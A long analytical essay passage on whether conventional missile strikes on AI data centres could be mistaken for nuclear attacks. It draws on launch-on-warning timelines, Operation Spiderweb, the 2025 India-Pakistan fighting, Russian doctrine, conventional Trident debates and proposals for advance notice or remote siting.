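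In 1975 RAND estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Detection and assessment as slow as in November 1979 would take about another eight minutes. That would leave about fifteen minutes of the attacking missiles' half-hour flight to find the president, explain the situation, get a decision and send out the order. Missiles fired by submarines near the coast would leave almost no time.

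Less is known about Russia. Soviet planners considered three options: striking first, launching on warning, and riding out an attack before retaliating. At first they doubted that their warning systems were good enough for launching on warning. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who studied the Soviet system, argued that launching on warning became central to that system as the sensors improved. President Vladimir Putin's remarks at a conference in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia still plans a counterstrike on warning, and China is building the means to launch one.

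### Would submarines let leaders wait?

Wright argues that a country with submarines at sea doesn't need to decide within minutes whether to launch. In 2015, a Russian attack that destroyed all 450 American land-based missiles would still have left about 1,050 warheads on submarine missiles. It seems absurd to him that 1,500 warheads would deter Russia but 1,050 would not. If launching early adds nothing to deterrence, even a small risk of doing so by mistake is too much.

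The argument is strong for the United States, especially against a Chinese salvo, because China has too few warheads for a full disarming strike. B in the rule above is small. American leaders could wait for the first explosions, see that they were conventional, and still have every submarine.

One reply is that leaders may fear for themselves rather than for their missiles. Submarines at sea still need someone to order them to fire. Hart and Goldwater warned that missiles from Soviet submarines could destroy much of the ground radars and command posts, which made it very important to use the few minutes before impact. A president who suspected that missiles heading for Northern Virginia were really aimed at Washington would have the same reason to hurry.

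The Soviet Union also responded to this fear by building Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders semi-automatically if commanders had lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons were going off. The National Security Archive notes that Blair was uneasy about so much automation in the hands of a few officers. But conventional explosions would not trigger Perimeter, and leaders who trusted it would have less reason to launch before they died. The danger would be in the hours before their deaths, if they had already decided to launch on warning.

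Another reply is that B is larger for China than for the United States. China relies more on silos and mobile launchers than on submarines, and it could lose the missiles in its silos if it waited.

Governments may also lose confidence in their submarines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, warns that AI able to find submarines and mobile launchers reliably could persuade a government that it would lose its own in a first strike. Chinese military researchers have expressed the same fear about American AI.

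### What forecasters make of the next steps

Recognising the attack is only part of what decides whether it leads to nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an attempt to put numbers on the rest. In 2024 its researchers held workshops on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six specialists and expert forecasters took part. Each workshop had four imaginary crises set in 2029, all beginning with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance of moving from each threshold to a higher one:

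0. The initial crisis
1. 100 more deaths
2. A nuclear alert by America's adversary
3. Nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. Nuclear use by the United States
5. Nuclear use by the adversary against an American state

Small disagreements about each step become very large when the probabilities are multiplied. A participant who saw a 10 per cent chance at each of the five steps would put the probability of the last at 1 in 100,000, while one who saw a 1 per cent chance at each would put it at 1 in 10 billion. The real disagreements were larger, and in one of the China crises the estimates for the last threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

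An American strike campaign against AI would start partway up this sequence. China would probably have alerted some of its nuclear forces during months of threats, so it might be at the second threshold before the first bomb fell. It could get there without the 100 deaths, since data centres employ few people. The next step would be nuclear use in the region, which most participants thought would probably begin with a demonstration rather than an attack. They disagreed about whether a conventional attack on an adversary's nuclear forces might lead that adversary to strike an American state. Specialists are divided over the same question about a raid near the silos at Hami.

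Some participants in the China workshop thought that one American strike killing many people would be more escalatory than a long exchange with the same number of deaths. If they are right, an attacker could reduce the risk of escalation by spreading its missiles over many waves, both because the deaths would be spread out and because each wave would look too small to be a disarming strike.

The exercise fits a Chinese attack on American data centres less well. In its sequence of events, the adversary uses nuclear weapons before the United States does. Participants could allow for American first use by skipping a step, but they generally gave that possibility little weight. In a Chinese missile campaign, the United States would be the one deciding whether to launch under attack. No scenario in the exercise began with hundreds of missiles heading for American territory.

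Because the participants' estimates varied so widely, the Carnegie Endowment put more trust in comparisons within each participant's answers. It calculated how much a 1 per cent cut in the chance of each step would reduce the chance of reaching the last step. Cuts near the top had the largest effect, but nobody had good ideas for making those steps less likely. Preventing nuclear alerts early in a crisis looked more practical, and governments have somewhat neglected it.

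That would be hard to do once missiles were in the air. In June 1980 bomber crews started their engines shortly after the first two missiles appeared on a screen, and Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape. A country whose data centres were under attack would have the same reason to get its bombers moving and take its mobile launchers out of their garages. The attacker's satellites might detect some of this, and its officers would then have to judge whether their opponent was protecting its nuclear forces or preparing to use them.

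## The 2025 attacks on Russian bomber bases and between India and Pakistan

Most of the missiles in the famous false alarms did not exist, but in May and June 2025 two nuclear powers were attacked with real weapons. India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, some of them linked to Pakistan's nuclear forces, and three weeks later Ukrainian drones burned Russian nuclear bombers on their airfields. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. A campaign against data centres would not target nuclear forces at all, but whether a government planning one should find these cases encouraging depends on why Pakistan and Russia held back.

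### Ukraine's attack on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service released small drones from cargo trucks deep inside Russia and flew them into parked aircraft. The operation, known as Spiderweb, took 18 months to prepare and used up to 117 drones, according to Tochnyi, a website that assessed the damage from satellite images. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target bases, including Belaya in Siberia and Olenegorsk in the Arctic. The attack on the fifth, Ukrainka in the Far East, failed when the munitions exploded on the way.

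Ukraine said it had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky put the damage at 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile bombers, and that Ukrainian government sources later spoke of at least 13 aircraft destroyed. Independent analysts could confirm the claim of 13 destroyed, but not the claim of 41 damaged or destroyed. According to The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*, satellite images showed 15 destroyed aircraft and drone footage showed up to 23. Satellite images may miss some damage from small explosive charges, so the true total could be higher.

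Russia's losses included at least seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, several shorter-range Tu-22M3s and at least one A-50 radar aircraft, according to Starchak (2025) in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*. Ukraine also claimed to have attacked Tu-160s, the other type of Russian heavy bomber, but the Arms Control Association found no evidence that Ukraine destroyed any (*Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*).

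Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons hardly changed. By Starchak's figures, Russia had between 60 and 73 heavy bombers, which made up 12 to 13 per cent of its strategic missiles and bombers. Losing seven removed about a tenth of the bombers but little more than 1 per cent of the whole force. Russia builds only one strategic bomber a year, so replacing the seven will take at least seven years.

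No public source gives a warning time, but it must have been very short. A small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in three minutes. Russia's early-warning satellites and radars had no rocket launch to detect or cross-border flight to track. By the time senior commanders heard of the attack, aircraft were probably already burning, and anyone on the airfield could see that the explosions were not nuclear. Russian leaders therefore never had to judge what an incoming weapon was before it landed.

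Some American officials worried about how Russia would respond. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* quotes Keith Kellogg, President Donald Trump's envoy, as saying that "risk levels are going way up" when someone attacks part of an opponent's nuclear forces. Trump said President Vladimir Putin had told him very strongly that Russia would have to respond. On 6 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine, by Ukraine's count, and the Russian Defence Ministry called this a response to "terrorist acts". The raid was large, but Russia had been bombing Ukraine in the same way for years.

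Russia also moved most of its remaining bombers to the Far East, according to The Insider's *Caught in the "Spiderweb"* (2025). Some now fly up to 10,000 extra kilometres on each mission against Ukraine.

Starchak attributes the lack of a nuclear response largely to how Russia had been using the bombers. For years Russia had used them to fire conventional cruise missiles at Syria and then Ukraine, which in practice made them conventional weapons and an obvious target for Kyiv. Their dual role seems to have made the attack easier to interpret, though a dual role usually has the opposite effect. The same could apply to a strike on Chinese DF-26 launchers that had just been firing at American bases, but not to a strike on silos, which have no conventional role.

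Starchak writes that Russian planners never built shelters for the bombers partly because they thought an attack was unlikely, since it might provoke a nuclear response. Ukraine attacked the bombers anyway and no nuclear response followed, so other countries may now be more willing to do the same.

### A nuclear threshold that includes salvo size

Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine less than seven months before the attack. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) sets out five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" that then cross the Russian border. Such means include aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic weapons. The Belfer Center notes that this condition was entirely new in 2024 and followed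 proposals Putin made that September.

The condition applies whatever the weapons carry or damage, so a large enough wave of conventional cruise missiles would meet it on crossing the border, before Russia knew their targets. Salvo size is therefore part of a stated nuclear threshold. The doctrine gives no number, apparently on purpose, since it lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among Russia's principles of deterrence. Meeting a condition only makes nuclear use possible, and the president decides whether to order it.

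The table applies the five conditions to Ukraine's attack and to a hypothetical campaign of 320 conventional missiles fired from abroad at data centres in Russia.

| Condition | Ukraine's attack in June 2025 | 320 missiles aimed at data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies | Not met | Met if any are ballistic |
| Use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | Not met | Not met |
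| Action against facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Bombers hit, but too few to disrupt a response | Not met unless shared radars or command posts are hit |
| Conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty or territory | Not met | Open to argument |
| Massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the border | Not met, because the drones took off inside Russia | Probably met |

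If Russia's threshold is read literally, an attack that destroyed nuclear bombers does not cross it, but an attack on computers probably does. In practice, Russia has been less strict than the text. Ukraine has sent more than a hundred drones across the border in a single raid many times, including during the data centre strikes of 2026, without any visible nuclear response. Russian leaders evidently do not count slow propeller drones from Ukraine as the kind of massed launch they had in mind. They might judge several hundred cruise missiles from another nuclear power very differently.

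The condition on conventional aggression also leaves them room for judgment. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* notes that the 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state". A critical threat to sovereignty is now enough, and a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power could argue that losing its data centres was such a threat.

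A single missile would be enough to meet the condition on ballistic missiles, which was already in the 2020 version. Russian officials explained the reasoning that year. In April Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, said that Russia would regard any attack with an American submarine-launched ballistic missile as a nuclear attack, whatever the missile carried. In August two officers of the General Staff, Andrei Sterlin and Alexander Khryapin, wrote in the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that Russia would assume any attacking ballistic missile was nuclear-armed, because nobody could tell in flight whether it was. They wrote that the leadership would then choose a response according to the situation.

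Ukraine tested this position on 19 November 2024, the day Putin approved the new doctrine, by firing American-made ATACMS ballistic missiles at a target in Russia's Bryansk region. Russia answered two days later with a conventional Oreshnik missile. The ATACMS has a range of about 300 kilometres and no nuclear version, so Russian officers who identified it had little reason to fear a nuclear warhead. They could not dismiss a Trident in the same way. Officers seem to drop the assumption that every ballistic missile is nuclear when they recognise a conventional type, and the assumption seems to matter most for types associated with nuclear weapons.

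Neither China nor the United States has published a similar condition about massed launches, so the Russian text is only indirect evidence of how either would react. But it shows that at least one nuclear power thinks a large conventional salvo may justify nuclear use before it lands.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought each other in 2025. Both are nuclear powers, and the data centre strikes of 2026 included no exchange between two such powers. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said belonged to militant groups, and four days of missile, drone and artillery fire followed. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) describes the fighting as the worst direct military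 violence between the two countries since 1999.

The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs the fighting between India and Pakistan from official briefings, wreckage and satellite images. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, including the supersonic BrahMos, which it developed with Russia. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, using the short-range Fatah-I and Fatah-II. Most or all of them probably missed or were shot down.

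The fighting peaked on the night of 9 to 10 May, when India struck at least eleven military sites. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* that several of these sites had some connection with nuclear weapons. They used Pakistan's repair contracts as evidence of which bases were damaged.

| Base | Connection with nuclear weapons | Evidence of damage |
|---|---|---|
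| Nur Khan, near Islamabad | Little more than a kilometre from the offices that manage the arsenal | Satellite images and repair contracts |
| Sargodha | F-16 base once thought to have a nuclear role, near possible weapon-handling tunnels in the Kirana Hills | Satellite images and contracts for runway repairs |
| Shahbaz, at Jacobabad | Fighters of types that analysts have linked to nuclear missions | Satellite images and repair contracts |
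| Masroor, in Karachi | Mirage aircraft, which many analysts think have a nuclear role | Repair contracts, though India did not name it as a target |

Whether India also hit the Kirana Hills is uncertain. The Stimson Center, writing within weeks of the ceasefire, found little evidence for the rumour and noted that at least one of the videos came from another conflict. Kristensen and colleagues think local videos suggest at least one explosion there, possibly accidental, with no apparent damage. India's air marshal denied targeting the site and said the air force did not even know what was there.

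India had reason to know how a strike on Nur Khan would look to Pakistan. The same air marshal reminded journalists at his briefing that the base was effectively in Islamabad. Indian media later reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared India would attack its command system next. If the reports are accurate, Pakistan saw a strike on an airfield as the possible start of a worse attack. China might see strikes on the air defences around Hami the same way.

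### Thirty seconds to judge a warhead

After the ceasefire, Pakistani politicians said their country had dangerously little time to judge whether an incoming Indian missile was nuclear-armed. In June Bilawal Bhutto-Zardari, a former foreign minister, said that in a future war Pakistan would have "about 30 seconds" to decide this from "a grainy little image", according to Geo News' *Indian actions boost nuclear risk in future conflict with Pakistan, warns Bilawal*. In July Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, said the military had already faced this decision, with only 30 to 45 seconds to analyse the BrahMos flying at Nur Khan, NDTV reports. He warned that a misjudgment could have led to nuclear war, according to the translation in Northeast Herald's *Pakistan had 30-45 seconds to respond*.

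Both men had political reasons to stress the danger. Bhutto-Zardari was leading a delegation that presented Pakistan's case in Washington, and Sanaullah was crediting Trump with stopping the war. The essay *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* calls the 30-to-45-second window unverified. No Pakistani officer has publicly described anyone making such a judgment in May.

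The number is physically plausible, though. A radar 30 metres above flat ground can first detect a missile flying at 15 metres when it is about 39 kilometres away. A BrahMos travels at up to about a kilometre a second, so it would arrive about 40 seconds later. A missile flying higher would give more warning.

Even the claim that the BrahMos is dual-capable is disputed. CISS, a Pakistani think tank, treats it as dual-capable and argues that Pakistan would have to plan for the worst. But Arab News' *Pakistan says India's use of nuclear-capable missiles boosts risk in future conflict* (2025) points out that India has not declared the missile nuclear-capable. During an attack, what Pakistani officers believe matters more than what India has declared, and the politicians' statements suggest that at least some Pakistanis believe the missile could be nuclear.

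Pakistan probably could not have fired a nuclear weapon in 40 seconds in any case. A former head of its missile development organisation said in 2013 that Pakistan kept each warhead in three or four parts, each in a different place, and assembled it "only at the eleventh hour". That description may be out of date, since in 2024 a former head of the arsenal spoke of an "operationally ready nuclear capability". Still, *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) finds no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing nuclear weapons in any of the five crises it covers. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022, so he knows its decisions unusually well but may have an interest in presenting them as responsible.

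The clearest public nuclear signal came at 7:30 on the morning of 10 May, when Reuters reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the nuclear arsenal. By 10:30 the defence minister was saying that no meeting had been scheduled. Trump said afterwards that he had prevented "a bad nuclear war". Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, cites Pakistani and Indian analysts who concluded that neither country made a nuclear threat or thought the other had.

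Some doubt remains because on 9 May, before the heaviest strikes, American officials received what CNN called "alarming intelligence", and Vice President J.D. Vance phoned India's prime minister. Nobody has published what the intelligence was. The Stimson Center suggests that the Americans may have seen Pakistan preparing to fire conventional ballistic missiles, or some change in its nuclear forces.

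### Why neither attack led to nuclear war

The attacks threatened only a small part of Russia's and Pakistan's nuclear forces. Ukraine used more than a hundred weapons but destroyed about 1 per cent of Russia's strategic missiles and bombers, and India damaged runways and hangars without trying to find warheads. An AI strike campaign could do even less damage to nuclear forces. But Russia and Pakistan learned how limited the attacks were from the damage, whereas a country watching several hundred missiles approach would have to predict what they would hit. Perkovich argues that a single incoming missile is easier to deal with than a larger attack, because leaders feel less need to respond at once.

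A peacetime accident supports him. In March 2022 India mistakenly fired a BrahMos missile, which came down in Pakistan, and Pakistan did not retaliate. In October 2024 Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel, which almost certainly has nuclear weapons but did not use them in response. But Israeli officers knew that Iran had no nuclear warheads, so the case shows only that a nuclear power can refrain from nuclear use after a large salvo when it is confident about what the missiles carry. American and Chinese officers would not have that confidence about each other's missiles.

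Russia and Pakistan could each explain the attacks as part of an existing conflict. Russia had been at war with Ukraine for more than three years. India and Pakistan were not at war when the first missiles landed, but Pakistan had been expecting an Indian attack for two weeks, and authorities had moved people out of likely targets. India also began by striking militant sites and avoiding Pakistani military targets, and Pakistan had experienced three days of conventional strikes before India hit Nur Khan. Months of threats over AI could partly substitute for an existing conflict, but a single large salvo in peacetime would not follow days of smaller strikes.

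Communication channels helped end the fighting in South Asia, but they were far too slow for anyone to use them to interpret a missile in flight. India struck Nur Khan at about 3 a.m. Indian time. According to a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave parliament, Pakistan's director of military operations first tried the hotline to his Indian counterpart at 9:15 a.m., but nobody answered. The two men spoke at 1:15 p.m., more than ten hours after the strike, and agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30 p.m. American officials had meanwhile been carrying messages between the governments.

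BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes much of the success of past crisis diplomacy in South Asia to "mutual confidence", meaning each side's trust that the other won't force it to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear escalation. An attacker that bombs data centres because it fears permanent domination would have trouble inspiring such confidence. The United States and China would also have no stronger outside power to mediate between them, and their hotlines would be most useful before launch.

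The attack on the bombers also gave Russian leaders no warning that they could misread. A campaign that used smuggled drones would have the same advantage, but a salvo of several hundred ballistic missiles would leave the target's leaders uncertain about the attack for minutes before the missiles landed.

Pakistan's behaviour in 2019 shows that leaders can also choose to wait. India bombed a site near Balakot at night, using aircraft that Pakistan believed could carry nuclear weapons. Yusuf and Zeb report that Pakistani leaders explicitly decided to wait for daylight to find out what India had hit. They then planned a limited conventional response. Two days after the bombing, when India was threatening to fire missiles that could carry conventional or nuclear warheads, Pakistani leaders still did not think India would use nuclear ones.

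India and Pakistan could wait partly because neither kept its nuclear weapons ready to fire. This applies least to a strike campaign against AI in the United States or Russia, which keep hundreds of missiles on alert, and it is becoming less true of China. It may not stay true in South Asia either. *Stability under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) describes Pakistan modernising its arsenal to survive drones, precision strikes and cyberattacks. Yusuf and Zeb warn that conventional attacks on nuclear weapons could one day happen while forces are at higher readiness. Even when a conventional attack does not lead to nuclear use, it can lead the attacked country to make its nuclear weapons quicker to fire before the next one.

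### A biased sample

India avoided Pakistani military targets on the first night, and Ukraine presumably judged that Russia would not respond with nuclear weapons. If leaders mostly attack when they think nuclear retaliation is unlikely, the record will contain few of the attacks most likely to provoke it. The political scientist James Fearon analysed such selection effects in a 2002 article on deterrence, which Perkovich cites.

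The cases available for study are also skewed towards attacks that did not lead to nuclear war, because such a war could have destroyed many of the people and records needed to study the attack that caused it.

The sample is also small. Five clashes are reasonably comparable: the Soviet-Chinese border fighting of 1969, the war between India and Pakistan in 1999, their exchanges in 2019 and 2025, and Ukraine's attack on the bombers. If each had the same independent 20 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, all five would still end without it about a third of the time. At 45 per cent, they would do so 5 per cent of the time. A broader definition might produce ten cases, but all ten would also end without nuclear use about 5 per cent of the time if the chance in each was 26 per cent. None of the clashes involved hundreds of long-range missiles that could have been carrying nuclear warheads,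 so the true risk of a strike campaign against AI could lie outside these ranges.

Perkovich describes one episode that might have ended differently. In the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces were retreating in Ukraine, American intelligence agencies put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at up to 50 per cent if its lines collapsed and its hold on Crimea was in doubt. The lines did not collapse that badly, and the episode counts as another case without nuclear use.

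## Conventional Trident, Oreshnik and other attempts to make a strike recognisable

In 2025 Russia and Pakistan could tell from the damage what had hit them. Governments have also looked for ways to make a long-range conventional missile recognisable while it is still in flight. The best-documented debate is about a 2006 American plan to put conventional warheads on some Trident submarine missiles, which had carried only nuclear ones.

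According to the Arms Control Association's *Off Target?*, conventional Trident was meant to let the president attack terrorists, weapons of mass destruction or other urgent targets anywhere in the world within 60 minutes. Bombers and cruise missiles need about an hour to fly 900 kilometres. The Arms Control Association reports that each of the 12 deployed missile submarines would have carried two conventional Tridents and 22 nuclear ones. With up to four warheads per conventional missile, the submarines would have carried at most 96 conventional warheads in total.

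Members of Congress feared that Russia would mistake the launch of a conventional Trident missile from a submarine for a surprise nuclear attack. They refused most of the $127 million the Pentagon requested for 2007. For 2008 they gave the Trident plan nothing and put $100 million into research on other fast conventional weapons. In his 2020 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Acton calls the refusal an exception, because Congress seldom has the votes to block a weapon over the risk of escalation. He thinks officials in peacetime tend to treat a small chance of nuclear war as zero, while they can easily count the money saved by using one missile for both nuclear and conventional strikes.

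### A handful of missiles and a large number

Congress had also asked the National Academies for advice. An 18-member committee disagreed with Congress in the National Research Council's *U.S. Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2008) and recommended that the Navy deploy the conventional Tridents if tests showed that they worked.

The committee's main reason, like Petrov's in 1983, was that a country detecting only two or three missiles would be very unlikely to take them for the start of a nuclear war. It would also lose few of its own weapons by waiting to find out what they were. The committee noted that Russian spokesmen had similarly said that the Norwegian rocket of 1995 puzzled and worried them but was too small an event to be an American attack.

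Russia could misread a conventional Trident in two ways. It might think that a missile aimed at a third country was heading for Russia, or it might correctly see that Russia was the target but wrongly conclude that the warhead was nuclear. The committee considered the mistake about the warhead more dangerous, because the United States would attack Russia or China only in a very tense crisis. It had difficulty imagining a case in which such an attack would be worth the risk. A strike campaign to slow AI in either country would be an attack of this kind.

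The committee was also much less reassuring about large numbers, warning that the launch of many conventional missiles might look like an attempted "disarming first strike". It judged that an attacker would need at least many hundreds to pose even a marginally plausible conventional threat to China's nuclear forces. China has since built 320 silos in the desert, so the number would be higher now. In a 2007 interim letter, the committee had considered using such weapons to open a major war, and thought the tension beforehand would make the target more likely to interpret the strike as a nuclear attack or the prelude to one. The committee's reasoning therefore counts against firing 320 missiles, even though it endorsed 24.

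A large force would also create risks before anyone fired it. The committee expected that several hundred additional missiles would cost tens of billions of dollars and take more than a decade to deploy, and that Russia and China would see it happening. Either country might respond by preparing to launch its nuclear weapons sooner, which would make a mistaken launch more likely.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that a nuclear power might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one and retaliate quickly to avoid losing its weapons. The committee thought this objection exaggerated. It is a weak argument against two Tridents, which threaten very few weapons, but a strong one against several hundred.

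### Gliders instead of ballistic missiles

The Pentagon later turned to boost-glide weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Conventional Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2021) describes a growing emphasis on hypersonic weapons that can manoeuvre in flight. Supporters had argued that a glider flies so differently from a nuclear ballistic missile that nobody would mistake it for one.

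In the Carnegie Endowment's *Silver Bullet?* (2013), Acton objected that gliders create destination ambiguity. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, he warned that a country with advanced early-warning systems might not know whether a manoeuvring weapon was about to destroy its nuclear forces.

The National Research Council committee's calculations show how much freedom a glider has. The committee assumed a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.2, meaning that the air holds the glider up with 2.2 times the force that slows it down. After a sharp turn through an angle θ, measured in radians, the fraction of its speed that remains is

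e^(−θ/2.2)

The committee used this formula for a glider pulling out of a dive, but it also works roughly for a sideways turn. A 45-degree turn leaves about 70 per cent of the glider's speed, and a 15-degree turn leaves 89 per cent. Seen from the silos at Yumen, the silos and data centres at Hami are about 15 degrees apart. By the committee's figures, a glider that levels off at 6.5 kilometres a second can still travel about 7,900 kilometres. Officers therefore could not rule out either target by calculating whether the glider had enough speed left to reach it.

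A glider heats up intensely for its whole flight, so satellites with suitable infrared sensors could follow it. They would show its current position, but not where it would turn next.

In 2020 Acton proposed that the United States, China and Russia agree not to acquire any intercontinental missile, including gliders, whose warhead might be either nuclear or conventional. He believed no nuclear power yet had such a missile. China has since fielded the DF-27, so the agreement would now have to include some disarmament. If every intercontinental missile were nuclear, China could not plan a missile campaign against data centres in Texas without planning a nuclear attack. But the ban would not cover the bombers and shorter-range cruise missiles that the United States would use against China. Acton also expected Beijing and Moscow to want something in return.

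### Paint, bases and cameras

Cold War treaties contain many ideas for telling weapons apart. *Paint the B-52s Brightly* (Parthemore and Dill, 2024) describes how the 1991 START treaty required bombers with different roles to look different. Small extensions on the wings helped inspectors identify the B-52Gs that carried nuclear cruise missiles. Another treaty let the Soviet Union keep building missile launchers if they had a different number of axles from the banned type.

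Features such as axles and paint help before launch, when satellites and inspectors have time to examine a weapon, and they work as well for 300 weapons as for three, but radar can't detect them on a missile in flight. The 2008 committee suggested a conventional Trident with two rocket stages instead of three, which an observer might recognise during launch. It admitted that probably only American sensors could do so with high confidence, but Russia would need to recognise the missile with its own sensors to be reassured.

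Separate bases would be more useful, because infrared satellites can locate every launch point in a large salvo. But the target would still have to believe that the bases hold only conventional missiles. Norway and Denmark had conventional versions of the American Honest John rocket during the Cold War, and their leaders worried that the Soviet Union would suspect hidden nuclear warheads. Acton suggests that governments could privately explain how their nuclear and conventional units differ, for instance in the vehicles that accompany them. He recognises that China might refuse, because the information could help the United States find Chinese nuclear launchers. The countries most afraid of a disarming strike therefore have the most reason to keep their nuclear and conventional weapons hard to tell apart.

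A distinct flight path mainly reassures countries that are not the target. A submarine, for example, can launch from a position where its missiles won't cross Russia. The path reassures the target country only if it stays well away from that country's silos and command posts, and no path to Hami or Omaha does.

The committee's most elaborate remedy combined inspections with cameras. Russian inspectors would first confirm that a missile had no nuclear warhead. A camera in the launch tube would then photograph the missile's nose about once an hour, with a time signal supplied by Russia so that the Americans could not send old pictures. At launch, the submarine would transmit the latest pictures and a pressure reading to show that this missile had left its tube. The committee also considered that the submarine might eject the conventional missile without lighting its motor and fire a nuclear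 one from another tube, which a motion sensor on the hull would reveal by recording two launches.

If this equipment works 99 per cent of the time, it would verify both conventional missiles on a submarine in 98 per cent of cases. With 320 missiles, the chance that it works on all of them is only 4 per cent, and on average about three would remain unverified. Three Tridents could carry 24 nuclear warheads, at eight each, far too few to disarm China or Russia but enough to kill either country's leaders.

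So the cameras could in principle show that even a large salvo was not a full nuclear disarming strike. But they would not show where the missiles were going, so they could not rule out a conventional attack on silos or mobile launchers. China would also have to agree in peacetime to a system for authenticating missiles fired at it, and then trust the system's messages during an attack that might have begun with hacking. China has never joined a treaty that lets foreign inspectors count the warheads on its missiles, and the last such treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026.

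### Oreshnik and the value of advance notice

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new missile called Oreshnik at Dnipro, a Ukrainian city with a large missile factory. It released six warheads that split into smaller projectiles, apparently with little or no explosive in them. Ukraine's air force at first announced that Russia had fired an intercontinental missile. The Pentagon said Russia had based Oreshnik on the RS-26, which has intercontinental range, and President Putin has said Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads.

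Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said that Russia had automatically notified the United States 30 minutes before the launch, through the channel the two countries keep for reducing nuclear risks. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received brief notice. Peskov added that Russia had no obligation to send one, because the missile was of intermediate range and the two countries' agreement on launch notices covers longer-range and submarine-launched missiles.

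American officers could believe this notice at little risk, because one missile could not disarm the United States and they could check within minutes that it was heading for Ukraine. Russia gave no such warning to Ukraine, which had no nuclear weapons to fire in response. The case is therefore good evidence that notice can stop a third country from thinking it is under attack, but poor evidence that it would calm the target. Russian officers might not believe such a notice, since the General Staff has said it assumes any ballistic missile attacking Russia is nuclear.

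Suppose the United States tells China that 320 incoming missiles carry conventional warheads and will hit only data centres. The message is evidence of a limited strike only to the extent that an attacker bombing data centres would be more likely to send it than an attacker trying to destroy China's nuclear forces. Half an hour before impact, both have a reason to send it. The disarming attacker gives up a little surprise, but if the message persuades China's leaders to wait, their missiles will still be in the silos when the warheads arrive. If both attackers are equally likely to send it, officers who put the chance of a disarming strike at 20 per cent before the message should still put it at 20 per cent afterwards.

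Giving a day's notice would be more convincing, because the target would have time to disperse its nuclear forces but not to move its data centres. Dispersal would defeat the purpose of a disarming strike. If a disarming attacker were only a tenth as likely to give a day's notice as one targeting data centres, the notice would reduce the odds of a disarming strike from 1:4 to 1:40, a probability of just over 2 per cent.

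The attacker would have to give up surprise to gain this credibility. The defender could evacuate its staff, which would save lives, but it could also prepare its air defences, copy its AI models, remove some chips or attack first. The warning would make the defender less likely to misread the strike, but its nuclear forces would be on high alert when the missiles arrived, so it could act on a mistake more easily. Parthemore and Dill still think that warnings could be better than silence, even if neither country can be sure that the other will believe them.

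### Remote sites and an agreed ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers remedies designed for AI. One is to build large data centres far from cities. This would make an attack easier to recognise only if the data centres were also far from missile silos. A gap of 200 kilometres would leave a reasonable margin for the 60-kilometre tracking error calculated earlier for a ballistic missile, but no fixed distance would give the same margin for a glider.

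Siting data centres away from nuclear forces requires nothing of the attacker, since the target decides where to build, but the target may not want to help. Acton suspects that some states use uncertainty about which warheads their missiles carry to strengthen deterrence, and a government could use the location of its data centres in the same way. A cautious attacker is less likely to bomb a data centre beside a missile field, because doing so might start a nuclear war. If the attacker bombs it anyway, both countries are in much greater danger.

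The other proposal is to make the MAIM ladder public, which would prepare duty officers for an attack on data centres. But the example ladder by Hendrycks and colleagues has a separate step for physical attacks on data centres and their power plants. The top step, broader hostilities, combines large-scale attacks on many data centres with threats to assets unrelated to AI. A campaign large enough to slow a whole country's AI development would belong on that top step, so duty officers could not infer from the ladder that the attack was only about AI.

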